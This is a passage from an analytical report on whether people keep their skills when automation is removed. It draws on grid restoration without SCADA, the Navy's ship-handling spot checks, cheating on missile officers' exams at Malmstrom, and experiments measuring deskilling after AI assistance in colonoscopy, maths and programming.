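FERC carried out the 2017 study with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory standards for the grid, and with NERC's regional bodies. An earlier joint review, FERC (2016), had examined the restoration plans of nine organizations but did not establish what would happen if SCADA failed during a blackout. The study team asked eight organizations to take part, promising not to identify them, and all eight agreed. It looked for organizations that had major responsibilities and experience with blackouts, hurricanes or severe winter weather, and that it "viewed as competent". The results may therefore make the industry as a whole look better prepared than it is.

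The team read each organization's procedures and drill results, visited it, and asked how its staff would cope with failures ranging from missing data at some substations to the loss of the entire system. Nobody switched anything off, so the study was much like a tabletop exercise.

All eight organizations said they could restore the grid without SCADA or EMS, and the team accepted this. They expected recovery from a widespread blackout to take more than a day even with the computers, and longer without them. The study does not say how much longer.

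The organizations had quite detailed plans for working by hand. Operators would give crews each switching instruction by phone or radio, and the crews would report voltages, damage and the remaining battery life. Once a crew had finished switching at a substation, some organizations would station people there only to read the meters, so that the more skilled staff could move on. Operators would call the power plants to learn the frequency.

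Control room staff would record all this on printed diagrams. Some organizations appoint "pinners", who mark the state of lines and breakers with colored pins or pens. One has a paper map of its entire transmission network with magnetic markers. Most use a spreadsheet to track how much spare generating capacity each island has before they connect the next block of customers. Staff also have to watch the units, because substation meters generally show amperes while control rooms work in megawatts.

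Restoring a grid without the control computers is more like the navigation task that most of Casner's pilots failed than like hand-flying. An examiner can easily see whether someone has closed the right breaker, but not whether an operator has an accurate picture of a network that changes with every phone call.

### Where the plans could run short

Every organization expected to need many more people to restore power without SCADA, and all said they had enough. Some of these people normally maintain or build lines and do not usually monitor substations. After one organization practiced restoration without SCADA, it decided to give such staff regular refresher courses.

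Getting people to the substations could also be difficult. Most organizations expected heavy traffic during a blackout, and one had arranged for helicopters. Crews would typically work 12-hour shifts, or up to 16 hours in an emergency. Substations generally lack enough food, water and toilets for a long stay, and nearby hotels might have no power.

The loss of SCADA would also increase the number of calls just when phone networks were under strain. All eight organizations worried that cell networks would be overloaded. Satellite phones were a common backup, but some organizations feared that too many people would use them, and the delay on the line makes conversation awkward. The organizations' own radio networks avoid some of these problems. The study team still recommended checking whether the backup links could handle the extra calls, which simply testing that a phone works would not show.

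Backup power for the substations was another weak point. Their batteries typically last at least eight hours, but the organizations expected restoration to take more than a day. Some had installed permanent generators at every substation on their restoration paths, and several had portable ones. One organization pointed out that even a priority contract for fuel could fail, because the depot's pumps need electricity to fill the delivery trucks and the trucks may be parked behind electric garage doors.

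The loss of the EMS matters less at first, because its analysis software is designed for a network that is already energized. Engineers can rely on simulations they ran when they wrote the plan. But as the islands grow and join, operators increasingly need to know whether one more failure would black out the restored grid. One organization planned to build a computer model that staff could update every few hours with readings from the field. Organizations might also keep the islands separate until SCADA returned, so that a mistake would black out only one of them, though customers would then be getting power from a more fragile grid.

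### Confidence without rehearsal

The eight organizations had trained operators to handle the loss of SCADA on an otherwise normal day, and to restore the grid with SCADA working, but by 2016 only a few had held exercises in which staff restored a dead grid without it. Facebook's storm drills had a similar gap, since they never took away the network that engineers needed for the repair.

The organizations that had tried the combination found practical problems. Crews needed security escorts at some locations, and staff improved the forms for recording meter readings after using them. Teamwork was critical because so many extra people had to work together. These findings are modest, but people could easily have missed them if they had only discussed the plan.

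The study team made five nonbinding recommendations. Organizations should check their backup voice links, plan for the extra staff and their needs, extend backup power at important substations, prepare analysis tools that work without SCADA, and practice restoration with SCADA unavailable.

The team suggested holding the practice sessions on the simulators operators already train on, with remote control and monitoring switched off. The operator would give instructions by voice, and training staff would enter each step into the simulator to see whether it worked. Operators could then make serious mistakes and see the consequences without causing a real blackout, which removes the main obstacle to testing restoration. The sessions would not test field crews unless they took part as well.

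### Ukraine, December 2015

The study team cited a recent attack in Ukraine as a reason for its work. On December 23, 2015, attackers broke into three electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US program on industrial control system security. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) calls these the first publicly acknowledged attacks to cause power outages.

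One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, told its customers that the intrusion lasted from 3:30 to 4:30 p.m. and disconnected 30 substations. Defense Daily's *Researchers Confirm Cyber Attacks Caused Ukraine Power Outages* reports that about 80,000 customers lost power. The attackers kept dispatchers from seeing the state of the grid, damaged SCADA computers to slow the recovery, and flooded the call centers so that customers could not report outages.

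The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. This restored power within hours, but the computers took much longer to recover. More than two months later, the affected sites were still running under "constrained operations", according to NDTV's *Sophisticated Attackers Hacked Ukrainian Electric Grid*. Staff therefore had to do some of the computers' work by hand long after the blackout ended.

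The Ukrainian companies probably still had this capability for several reasons, though nobody measured their effects. Their breakers had manual controls, and their crews knew how to use them. Distribution crews everywhere switch equipment on site during maintenance and after storms, which keeps the skill in use. If remote control was still fairly new to these companies, experienced staff may also have remembered working without it, much as some Romanian doctors remembered paper charts.

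The task was also much easier than a black start, because the attackers had disconnected local networks from a national grid that was still running. Crews had to reconnect customers but did not have to start power plants, balance small islands or join them together. The episode is good evidence that people could operate substations by hand, but weak evidence that the same companies, or the eight in the US study, could rebuild a dead grid without computers.

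### What North American rules require

NERC's standards make both restoration training and black-start tests mandatory. EOP-005 covers restoration and black-start plants, and EOP-006 covers coordination between organizations. NERC asked FERC to approve the third version of each in March 2017, as McLellan, Keppeler and Singh (2017), in *Electric Reliability Update*, reported. That version sets these minimums:

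| Who or what | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Black-start generator | A test at least once every three calendar years |
| Restoration plan | Verification by analysis, simulation or testing at least every five years |
| Control room operators | Restoration training every year |
| Field crews with restoration tasks outside their normal work | Two hours of training every two calendar years |
| Staff who start black-start generators | Two hours of training every two calendar years |
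| Reliability coordinators | Two drills, exercises or simulations a year |

In the generator test, plant staff have to start the unit without power from the grid. They also have to energize a bus, the set of conductors to which a station's lines connect, or show that the unit could do so. This tests the machine and gives the staff some practice. But the test can end at the plant's own equipment, without anyone having to send power down a long line, start another plant or supply customers, so a pass is almost no evidence of what the grid operators can do.

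The rules require field crews and plant staff to attend two hours of training every two years, but not to show that they can do the task. Two years is almost four times as long as people took, on average, to lose half of their trained accuracy in Tatel's analysis, though that analysis covered other kinds of tasks.

These minimums do not require anyone to rehearse a restart without SCADA. A separate standard, EOP-008, requires an annual test of what happens when a control center fails, including at least two continuous hours of running from the backup. This is a good test of failover, but operators at the backup normally have computers too. An organization could meet all these requirements without finding out whether its operators can restore a grid from telephone reports.

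### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. The voltage rose too high, generators disconnected, and each disconnection pushed the voltage up further.

Operators could do little to stop the Iberian blackout because the final cascade took less than a minute, according to the timeline in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Spain had equipment that could lower the voltage, but operators switched it manually and had no time to connect the rest of it. The investigators want to automate such steps, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, much as Bainbridge advised for failures that unfold in seconds. Restoration took hours, so people had time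 to think.

Spain restored power quickly for a blackout of this size. INESC TEC reports that by 10 p.m. it was meeting 43.3% of demand and had re-energized 421 of 680 substations. By 7 a.m. the next day it had restored 99.95% of supply, according to the Spanish government's report. The table combines that report's chronology with times from ENTSO-E (2025) and a count of islands from Power Peak Digest, a trade publication.

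| Resource | What happened |
|---|---|
| Eastern part of the connection with France | Live again at 1:35 p.m. |
| Power from Morocco | Returned at 2:34 p.m., when operators restarted the southern island |
| Outside supply for Spain's nuclear plants | Confirmed at every plant by 2:46 p.m. |
| Spain's black-start plants | Eight islands running by 3:30 p.m., but several plants could not do their part |
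| Portugal's two black-start plants | Started successfully at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m., after failed attempts |
| Line from Spain to Portugal | Carried power from 6:36 p.m. |
| Breaker on another line to Portugal | Failed at 9:39 p.m.; line connected at 2:37 a.m. |
| Remote control of distribution substations | Failed at several sites, so crews had to travel |

The connections to France and Morocco were particularly valuable because Spain could draw power from them and did not have to restart everything from its own plants. Portugal borders only Spain, which had also lost power, and had to wait more than three and a half hours for its first successful black start. Power from Spain then sped up Portugal's recovery.

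Several Spanish plants that were required to start without outside power could not do so stably, according to the Spanish government. They joined the grid only after power reached them from another electrical island, which slowed the restoration of the main network. The public version of the report does not name the plants.

The word "stably" suggests that some of these plants could start but not keep running in a small, fluctuating island. If so, a brief start-up test could have missed the problem. A test in which the plant supplied a line and then took on blocks of load would be closer to the real task, but it would cost more and disturb more of the grid.

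Spain also had a partial version of the failure that FERC had studied. Several distribution companies could not control some of their substations remotely, even after the voltage had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers, so staff had to drive there and switch the equipment on site. Control centers had trouble contacting these crews, and in some cases the national operator had trouble contacting the distribution companies. The eight US organizations had worried about this combination of extra travel and unreliable phones.

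The long wait for power also supports the concern about batteries. At 10 p.m., almost nine and a half hours after the blackout began, 259 of the 680 substations in INESC TEC's count had not been re-energized. A US substation battery that lasted only the typical minimum of eight hours would have run out by then. Spanish batteries may last longer, and other faults may explain the trouble with remote control.

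After the blackout, the European investigators recommended mandatory black-start tests every three years, and again after significant changes to a plant's voltage regulator or protection systems, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Retesting after such changes makes sense because they can alter how the plant behaves when it is cut off from the rest of the grid. In May 2026, The Portugal Post listed more frequent black-start tests among the recommendations that Portugal had yet to complete.

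More start-up tests should make the plants more dependable, but they do not test the people who have to manage when a plant fails. Spanish and Portuguese operators rebuilt the grid within a day despite failed starts, collapsing islands and a faulty breaker, which is strong evidence of their skill. But the remote-control failures described by the Spanish government affected only some distribution substations, so the recovery did not show how the operators would manage with no SCADA at all.

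A simulator exercise could recreate the same setbacks with SCADA switched off. Its planners could make a black-start plant fail on its first attempt, jam a breaker between two islands, and cut some of the phone links without warning the operators. They could then record how long the operators took to restore power to the first customers and how many islands collapsed, and compare this with the same exercise run with SCADA working.

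## Armed forces: snap checks of ship-handling and examinations that were gamed

Missile crews, like grid operators, train for a task that most of them will never perform. Naval officers steer ships whenever they are at sea but seldom face a sudden risk of collision in heavy traffic. Both services therefore depend on tests to find out whether their people are competent.

In early 2018 the US Navy tested a random sample of its junior officers and found problems with most of them. The US Air Force tested its missile officers every month, and at one base dozens of them shared answers over two years. These were not strictly tests of manual capability, because neither service took automation away. But they help show what makes a test of people informative, and an AI-off drill can go wrong in the same ways.

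### The Navy's spot checks

In the summer of 2017 two US destroyers, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The Navy's reviews found that poor training and inexperience in ship-driving had contributed to the collisions. The Navy then decided to test its officers of the deck, who are in charge of a ship when the captain and other senior officers are not on the bridge. According to the US Navy's *Surface Warfare* (2018), Captain Scott Robertson, head of the Surface Warfare Officers School, did not believe the surface fleet had done this before.

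From January to March 2018, the school tested 164 officers from 61 ships, all on their first tour and qualified as officers of the deck, according to *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019). It picked them at random and made the test mandatory. Some captains tried to send their "most seasoned" officers, but the Navy refused, The Washington Times (2018) reported.

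The Navy gave some warning of the checks by announcing in February which ports came next. Officers at those ports could reread the rules, but they didn't know whether the school would pick them or what it would ask. Each officer had to sign an agreement not to reveal the questions or the scenario.

The assessment took 35 minutes, according to Navy Times' *Officers of the deck to go through competency tests* (2018). Officers filled in a survey about their experience, then took a written exam, half on the "rules of the road" (the international rules for avoiding collisions) and half on navigation and seamanship. The school's staff then briefed them, as the officer going off watch would, on the ship's course and speed, the weather, the traffic, a recent engineering fault and the captain's standing orders.

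In the bridge simulator, the officer set up the radar and the electronic navigation system and took charge. An assessor who had commanded a ship played the captain. Other staff played the junior members of the bridge team, in civilian clothes so that their rank would not intimidate anyone. The ship then sailed through moderately busy shipping lanes and met a scripted series of hazards. For each hazard, the assessor graded whether the officer applied the rules correctly, communicated with the captain and the other vessel, and carried out the maneuver as agreed.

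| Overall result | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18% |

The figures come from *Navy Readiness* (2019), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018) reports that many of the officers struggled to act decisively when a collision was imminent. They failed more in judgment under pressure than in steering, much as the airline pilots had trouble with unexpected emergencies.

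News reports stressed that assessors had concerns about more than 80% of the officers. But the middle grade was very broad, and Cunha and Dearth point out that an officer who got it had arguably passed. The assessors had no common method for combining grades into an overall result. Most ports had only one assessor, so differences between ports could be due to how each assessor graded.

School officials told GAO that the 29 lowest-rated officers had violated fundamental rules, among other problems, and probably should not have been qualified. They came from 20 ships. Eight of those ships also had an officer who finished with no concerns, so captains were giving the same qualification to people with very different abilities.

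### Fifteen years without a measurement

In 2003 the Navy replaced a six-month classroom and simulator course for new officers with software they studied aboard their first ship. This saved about $50 million a year. In 2010 GAO found that the Navy had no way to measure how the change affected officers' performance and recommended that it develop one. The Navy agreed but never developed one, although it returned to classroom and simulator training in late 2010.

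The officers tested in 2018 had therefore not learned from the software. Their nine-week basic course had included 113 hours on ship-driving, 32 of them in a simulator. But officers who joined between 2003 and 2010 had probably reached the middle ranks by then, and some would have been teaching newcomers on board, so the cut in training could have affected even people who joined after it ended.

The Navy made things worse by taking in more junior officers than its ships had places for, so they competed for time on the bridge. It also left each captain to decide who was ready, without a common standard. In one of GAO's group discussions, officers said they had qualified without ever standing watch at sea.

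Nobody can say when the weakness began, because the Navy had no earlier results for comparison. If it began with the 2003 cut, it went unmeasured for about 15 years. GAO issued its warning seven years before the collisions. The check took three months once the Navy decided to run it.

### Repairing the weakness

Fixing the problem has taken much longer. GAO reports that the Navy planned to raise required ship-driving training for early-career officers from 174 hours to 535 by 2021, and to spend about $467 million on courses and simulators through fiscal year 2025. In an early trial, the school gave its test to 18 trainees who had taken a pilot version of a new course but had never been to sea. Some of them outperformed qualified officers with more than a year at sea. The trainees had just finished the course, though, so the trial did not show how much they would remember later.

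When the school tested another 66 officers in 2019, their scores were almost identical to those of 2018 (Cunha and Salazar, 2020, *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*). Navy officials told GAO that the first 38 officers tested that year had taken the basic course before the changes, so the similar scores don't show that the new training failed.

The 2019 survey also showed that some officers got little practice. The median officer had 200 hours of experience in the role, but one in 20 had 18 hours or less. Most had not stood watch in the previous 90 days. In 2018, officers with more than 60 days in the role were 15 percentage points more likely to pass, but Cunha and Salazar found no such relationship in the smaller 2019 sample.

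Senior officials told GAO that it might take 16 years or more to find out whether the new training produces better captains, which is a strong reason to keep testing junior officers in the meantime. GAO urged the Navy to continue the spot checks. According to a later status update to GAO's *Navy Readiness*, the Navy completed a second fleet-wide round in April 2020, then replaced these rounds with ten checks spread over each officer's career, all in place by March 2022. By February 2024 the Navy had compared the results with the sea-time logbooks of more than 1,400 officers.

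The Navy now has far more data, but it comes from tests that officers know about in advance. GAO had warned that a check at the end of a course gives a less accurate picture of how well officers handled ships before the course. Some of the career checks have serious consequences. In 2018 the school limited attempts at the ship-handling test for future commanders to three, and five of the 256 officers it assessed that year lost the chance to advance. The Navy should keep unfit officers from commanding ships, but such a test also gives every officer a reason to study for it in particular. A small random check alongside the ten career checks would show whether officers who do well on scheduled tests also handle ships well on an ordinary day.

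### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is responsible for 150 nuclear missiles. In 2014 its missile officers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions, and had a session in a simulator. The pass mark was 90%, so an officer could get three questions wrong and still pass.

On January 15, 2014, the Air Force announced that officers had been cheating on tests (Lowther, *A year later*, 2015). Agents looking into drug use had found test material on officers' phones. According to the US Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), the official investigation found that the cheating dated back as far as November 2011 and continued until November 2013. Four officers were at the center of it, and they and others shared answers by text message and photograph.

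Investigators confirmed the allegations against 79 officers at a base with roughly 200 missile officers. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without success, and five had known about the cheating and said nothing.

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, said that none of the officers involved had needed the answers to pass. They wanted 100% because their commanders treated anything less as a failure and in some cases used the scores alone to decide on promotions. The results of a retest support his claim, although the officers who took it had every reason to study. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 missile officers from across the force took the exam again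 after the scandal broke and 95.6% passed, in line with past results.

So the old pass rate may have been roughly right, but the scores no longer contained the detail that justifies testing every month. If an officer who would have scored 90% gets 100% with a friend's help, his instructors never learn which three questions he could not answer. If the whole squadron slips from 98% to 91% over two years, cheating keeps the scores perfect, and its commander misses a decline that a monthly test ought to reveal before anyone fails.

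*Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) quotes investigators who said senior leaders wanted a "zero defect" force, in which "perfection is the standard". Mistakes in training could keep officers off duty and hurt their careers, so officers came to see admitting errors as "counterproductive". Malmstrom's own staff wrote the tests, which put the answers within easy reach. Leaders also pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Commanders had less reason to ask how officers were getting their scores when those scores were high.

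Wilson said the cheating would probably never have happened without the three members of the central group who were also under investigation over drugs. This fits badly with his view that the pressure for perfection existed throughout the missile force. Investigators questioned crews at the other two missile bases but found no grounds to search their phones, so the lack of evidence of cheating there is only mildly reassuring.

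A live exercise at Malmstrom was much more revealing. It tested different people doing a different job, but they couldn't pass it with answers from a friend's phone. In the summer of 2013, the base's security forces failed to quickly recapture a missile silo from simulated attackers. An internal review called this a "critical deficiency", and the Air Force expanded their training, according to Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014).

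### How the Air Force changed the examinations

Wilson announced that the written tests would become pass or fail, with no record of the score. He also planned to evaluate missile crews much as the Air Force evaluates aircrews. Over a 17-month cycle, each officer would take an open-book and a closed-book test, handle an emergency in the simulator, and work a normal duty shift under observation. The Air Force was also considering drawing quarterly tests from a published file of questions.

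If everyone has the questions, nobody gains by leaking them. A published list suits facts that every officer has to know, but it can't show how an officer would handle a new problem, which has to be tested in the simulator and on observed shifts.

The pass-or-fail rule removes the reason to cheat for a perfect score, but it also discards the scores that could reveal a slow decline in skill. The Air Force could have kept the scores without names and tracked each squadron's average without giving any officer a reason to inflate it.

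The Air Force Academy also investigated nearly 100 cadets for suspected cheating on the general-knowledge tests that freshmen take online every week, according to MOAA's *Air Force Academy Investigating Nearly 100 Cadets for Cheating, Honor Code Violations*.

### Random selection and hidden questions

Officers at Malmstrom could cheat easily because everyone took the tests and colleagues could pass on the questions, and they had a motive because a perfect score helped their careers. Navy officers had much less opportunity and reason to cheat on the ship-handling check. A shipmate who had taken it could describe it despite the secrecy agreement, but most officers would never take it. The assessors came from outside the ship, and the Navy said it did not intend to punish anyone.

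The two services differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much each precaution mattered. The Navy's written exam offers a closer comparison, because officers of the deck already had to score at least 90% on a rules-of-the-road test every month. Cunha and Dearth report that the pass rate was low when the school set its own questions on the same subject. The school's questions may have been harder or covered more ground, but a captain who relied on the monthly results would have overestimated what these officers knew.

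The Navy gave every officer the same scenario, which made the results comparable but meant that one officer could spoil the check by describing the scenario to others. A school that repeats such a check every year needs several scenarios of similar difficulty.

A test cannot be entirely free of consequences. After each check, the assessor sent the result to the officer's captain, who could hardly leave the officer in charge of the ship if it showed a breach of basic collision rules. A fair arrangement would be to retrain such officers before they stand watch again and keep the result out of their promotion files.

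### The case against surprise

Random selection with hidden questions is a mild form of surprise. Organizations can go further and start an exercise without telling the people on duty that it is one, but that can be dangerous. On January 13, 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. The Federal Communications Commission's investigation found that the recorded message contained the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." One employee believed it and sent a real warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

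People can also mistake a real attack for an exercise. On September 11, 2001, the US air defense command was running one when civilian controllers called to report a hijacked airliner. The officer who answered asked whether this was "real-world or exercise". The 9/11 Commission concluded that the misunderstanding lasted only seconds and that the extra staff on duty may even have helped. But in an organization that holds many realistic drills, staff will ask that question more often and will not always get an answer so quickly.

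Surprise tests can also damage employees' trust in their organization. Wilson said that constant testing and inspection had alienated Malmstrom's junior officers from their commanders. Those tests were mostly predictable, and people who expect a surprise test at any moment might well become even more reluctant to admit mistakes. Surprise tests are also open to an ethical objection, since employees cannot agree to a test they don't know about. Drills also take people away from their work. Cunha and Dearth considered a longer check with several maneuvers, but noted that it would use simulator time that ships need for training.

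The Navy's compromise seems right for most purposes. The Navy told officers that checks were coming, but not who would take them or what they contained, and it used a simulator, where a mistake could not damage a ship. This gave up some realism, as simulator tests of pilots do. An organization that needs to test the staff on duty should let someone present stop the drill, mark every message as part of an exercise, and tell the supervisors of both shifts about it. Hawaii's agency fell short on the last two.

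### Bringing back the stars

The Navy has also revived a manual skill, celestial navigation. An officer uses a sextant to measure how high the sun or a star is above the horizon, and calculates the ship's position from several such measurements. The Navy stopped teaching this to new officers in the 2000s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. The Naval Academy brought it back in 2015, mainly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals, but students got only a few hours of instruction.

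Merchant navy cadets have to show that they can use a sextant. In one of the Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *All Deck Assessments*, the student must correct a sextant's errors in a set order and leave a remaining error of less than one minute of arc. An uncorrected error of that size would put a measured position line off by about one nautical mile. The assessment covers only one step of celestial navigation and tests students who have recently learned it, but it sets a standard that they can fail to meet.

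The Navy's 2018 check did not test celestial navigation, since officers navigated the simulator run with radar and electronic charts. The decision to teach celestial navigation again does not show that officers can use it at sea. The Navy could test this at little expense and with little risk. On an ordinary voyage, a captain could hide the satellite position from a randomly chosen officer for a day, monitor it on another screen, and compare it with the position the officer works out by sextant.

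## Experiments that take AI away: endoscopists, students and programmers

Researchers have now run withdrawal tests on people who use AI, taking it away as Casner and colleagues did when they switched off pilots' flight management computers. These experiments are the closest existing model for checking whether staff have come to depend on AI. But people can score poorly for several reasons, and they may score well because they avoided the hardest work.

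### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

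Four Polish clinics installed such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors could not choose when to use it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was installed with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after installation to give doctors time to get used to the system.

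Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A clinic that looked only at the later months would have concluded that AI raised detection by about three points, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) illustrates the same error with invented scores. If performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, the apparent benefit of AI grows from 10 points to 15, even though people are doing worse both with and without it.

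The Polish study has serious weaknesses, most of which Budzyń and colleagues point out. It compared the periods before and after without randomization, so any other change between them could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. The doctors may also have rushed more, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection of the bowel took. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical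 reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Chance may also have contributed. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. An unusually high figure often falls toward the average on the next measurement, even if nothing else has changed.

The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.062 and 0.063). They found cancers in six of the earlier patients and eight of the later ones. If they were missing more adenomas, the additional ones they missed were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

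Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation for the drop in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argued that doctors with AI may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. They did not think this "skill reallocation" was harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied, describing their study as a way to generate hypotheses and calling for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

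### No decline in Norway or Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured whether the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across, because Norway's registry records this.

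| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it. Their rate afterward still looks higher than at the start, but almost all of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

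This is reassuring, but it does not rule out the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which the Polish doctors may have been the most likely to miss. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians either. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool and not used it effectively. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

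Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any decline may fade once doctors stop using the tool. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors there worked both with and without it for three years, and their detection without AI did not decline, which makes this explanation less convincing.

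Over three years, however, doctors can improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers said that the studies differ too much in length, patients and methods to settle the question. The Polish figure gives hospitals a good reason to measure their own doctors, but it is not a reliable estimate of the typical rate of decline.

### Fractions after the assistant disappears

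A randomized experiment avoids many of the problems in the Polish study, because an outside event such as the suspension of a screening program affects both groups. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

In the first experiment, everyone was given 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and participants had to do the last three alone. The other group worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right.

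The other two experiments followed the same pattern, one with fractions and one with reading comprehension questions. The table shows the results for the last three problems in each.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
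| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI but only 6 of the 191 in the group with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group.

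Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone on easy fractions before anyone had AI. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and later took it away, so both groups saw the screen change. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the result.

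People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments do not show the loss of an established skill. The comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems unaided, and some of the gap between the groups may reflect that practice. Liu and colleagues emphasize persistence because people who had used AI were more likely to skip problems, at least in the first and third experiments. But the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solving, so even if the AI group could have solved every additional problem it skipped, about half of the gap would remain.

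The researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Heydari describes a longer field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students given an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it but did worse than a comparison group afterward. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided the harm.

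### Programmers learning a new library

Office workers often use AI for tasks they have never done by hand. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

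The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, where programmers had to find what was wrong with a piece of code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them to debug.

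Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens. Four people who had the AI write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and dealt with errors themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, but the pattern resembles the one in Liu's second experiment.

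Most of the programmers had at least seven years of coding experience, so experienced staff can also fail to learn something new when AI does the work. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, so people still had to work out what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less with the agents many programmers now use, which need fewer instructions.

### What a drop can mean

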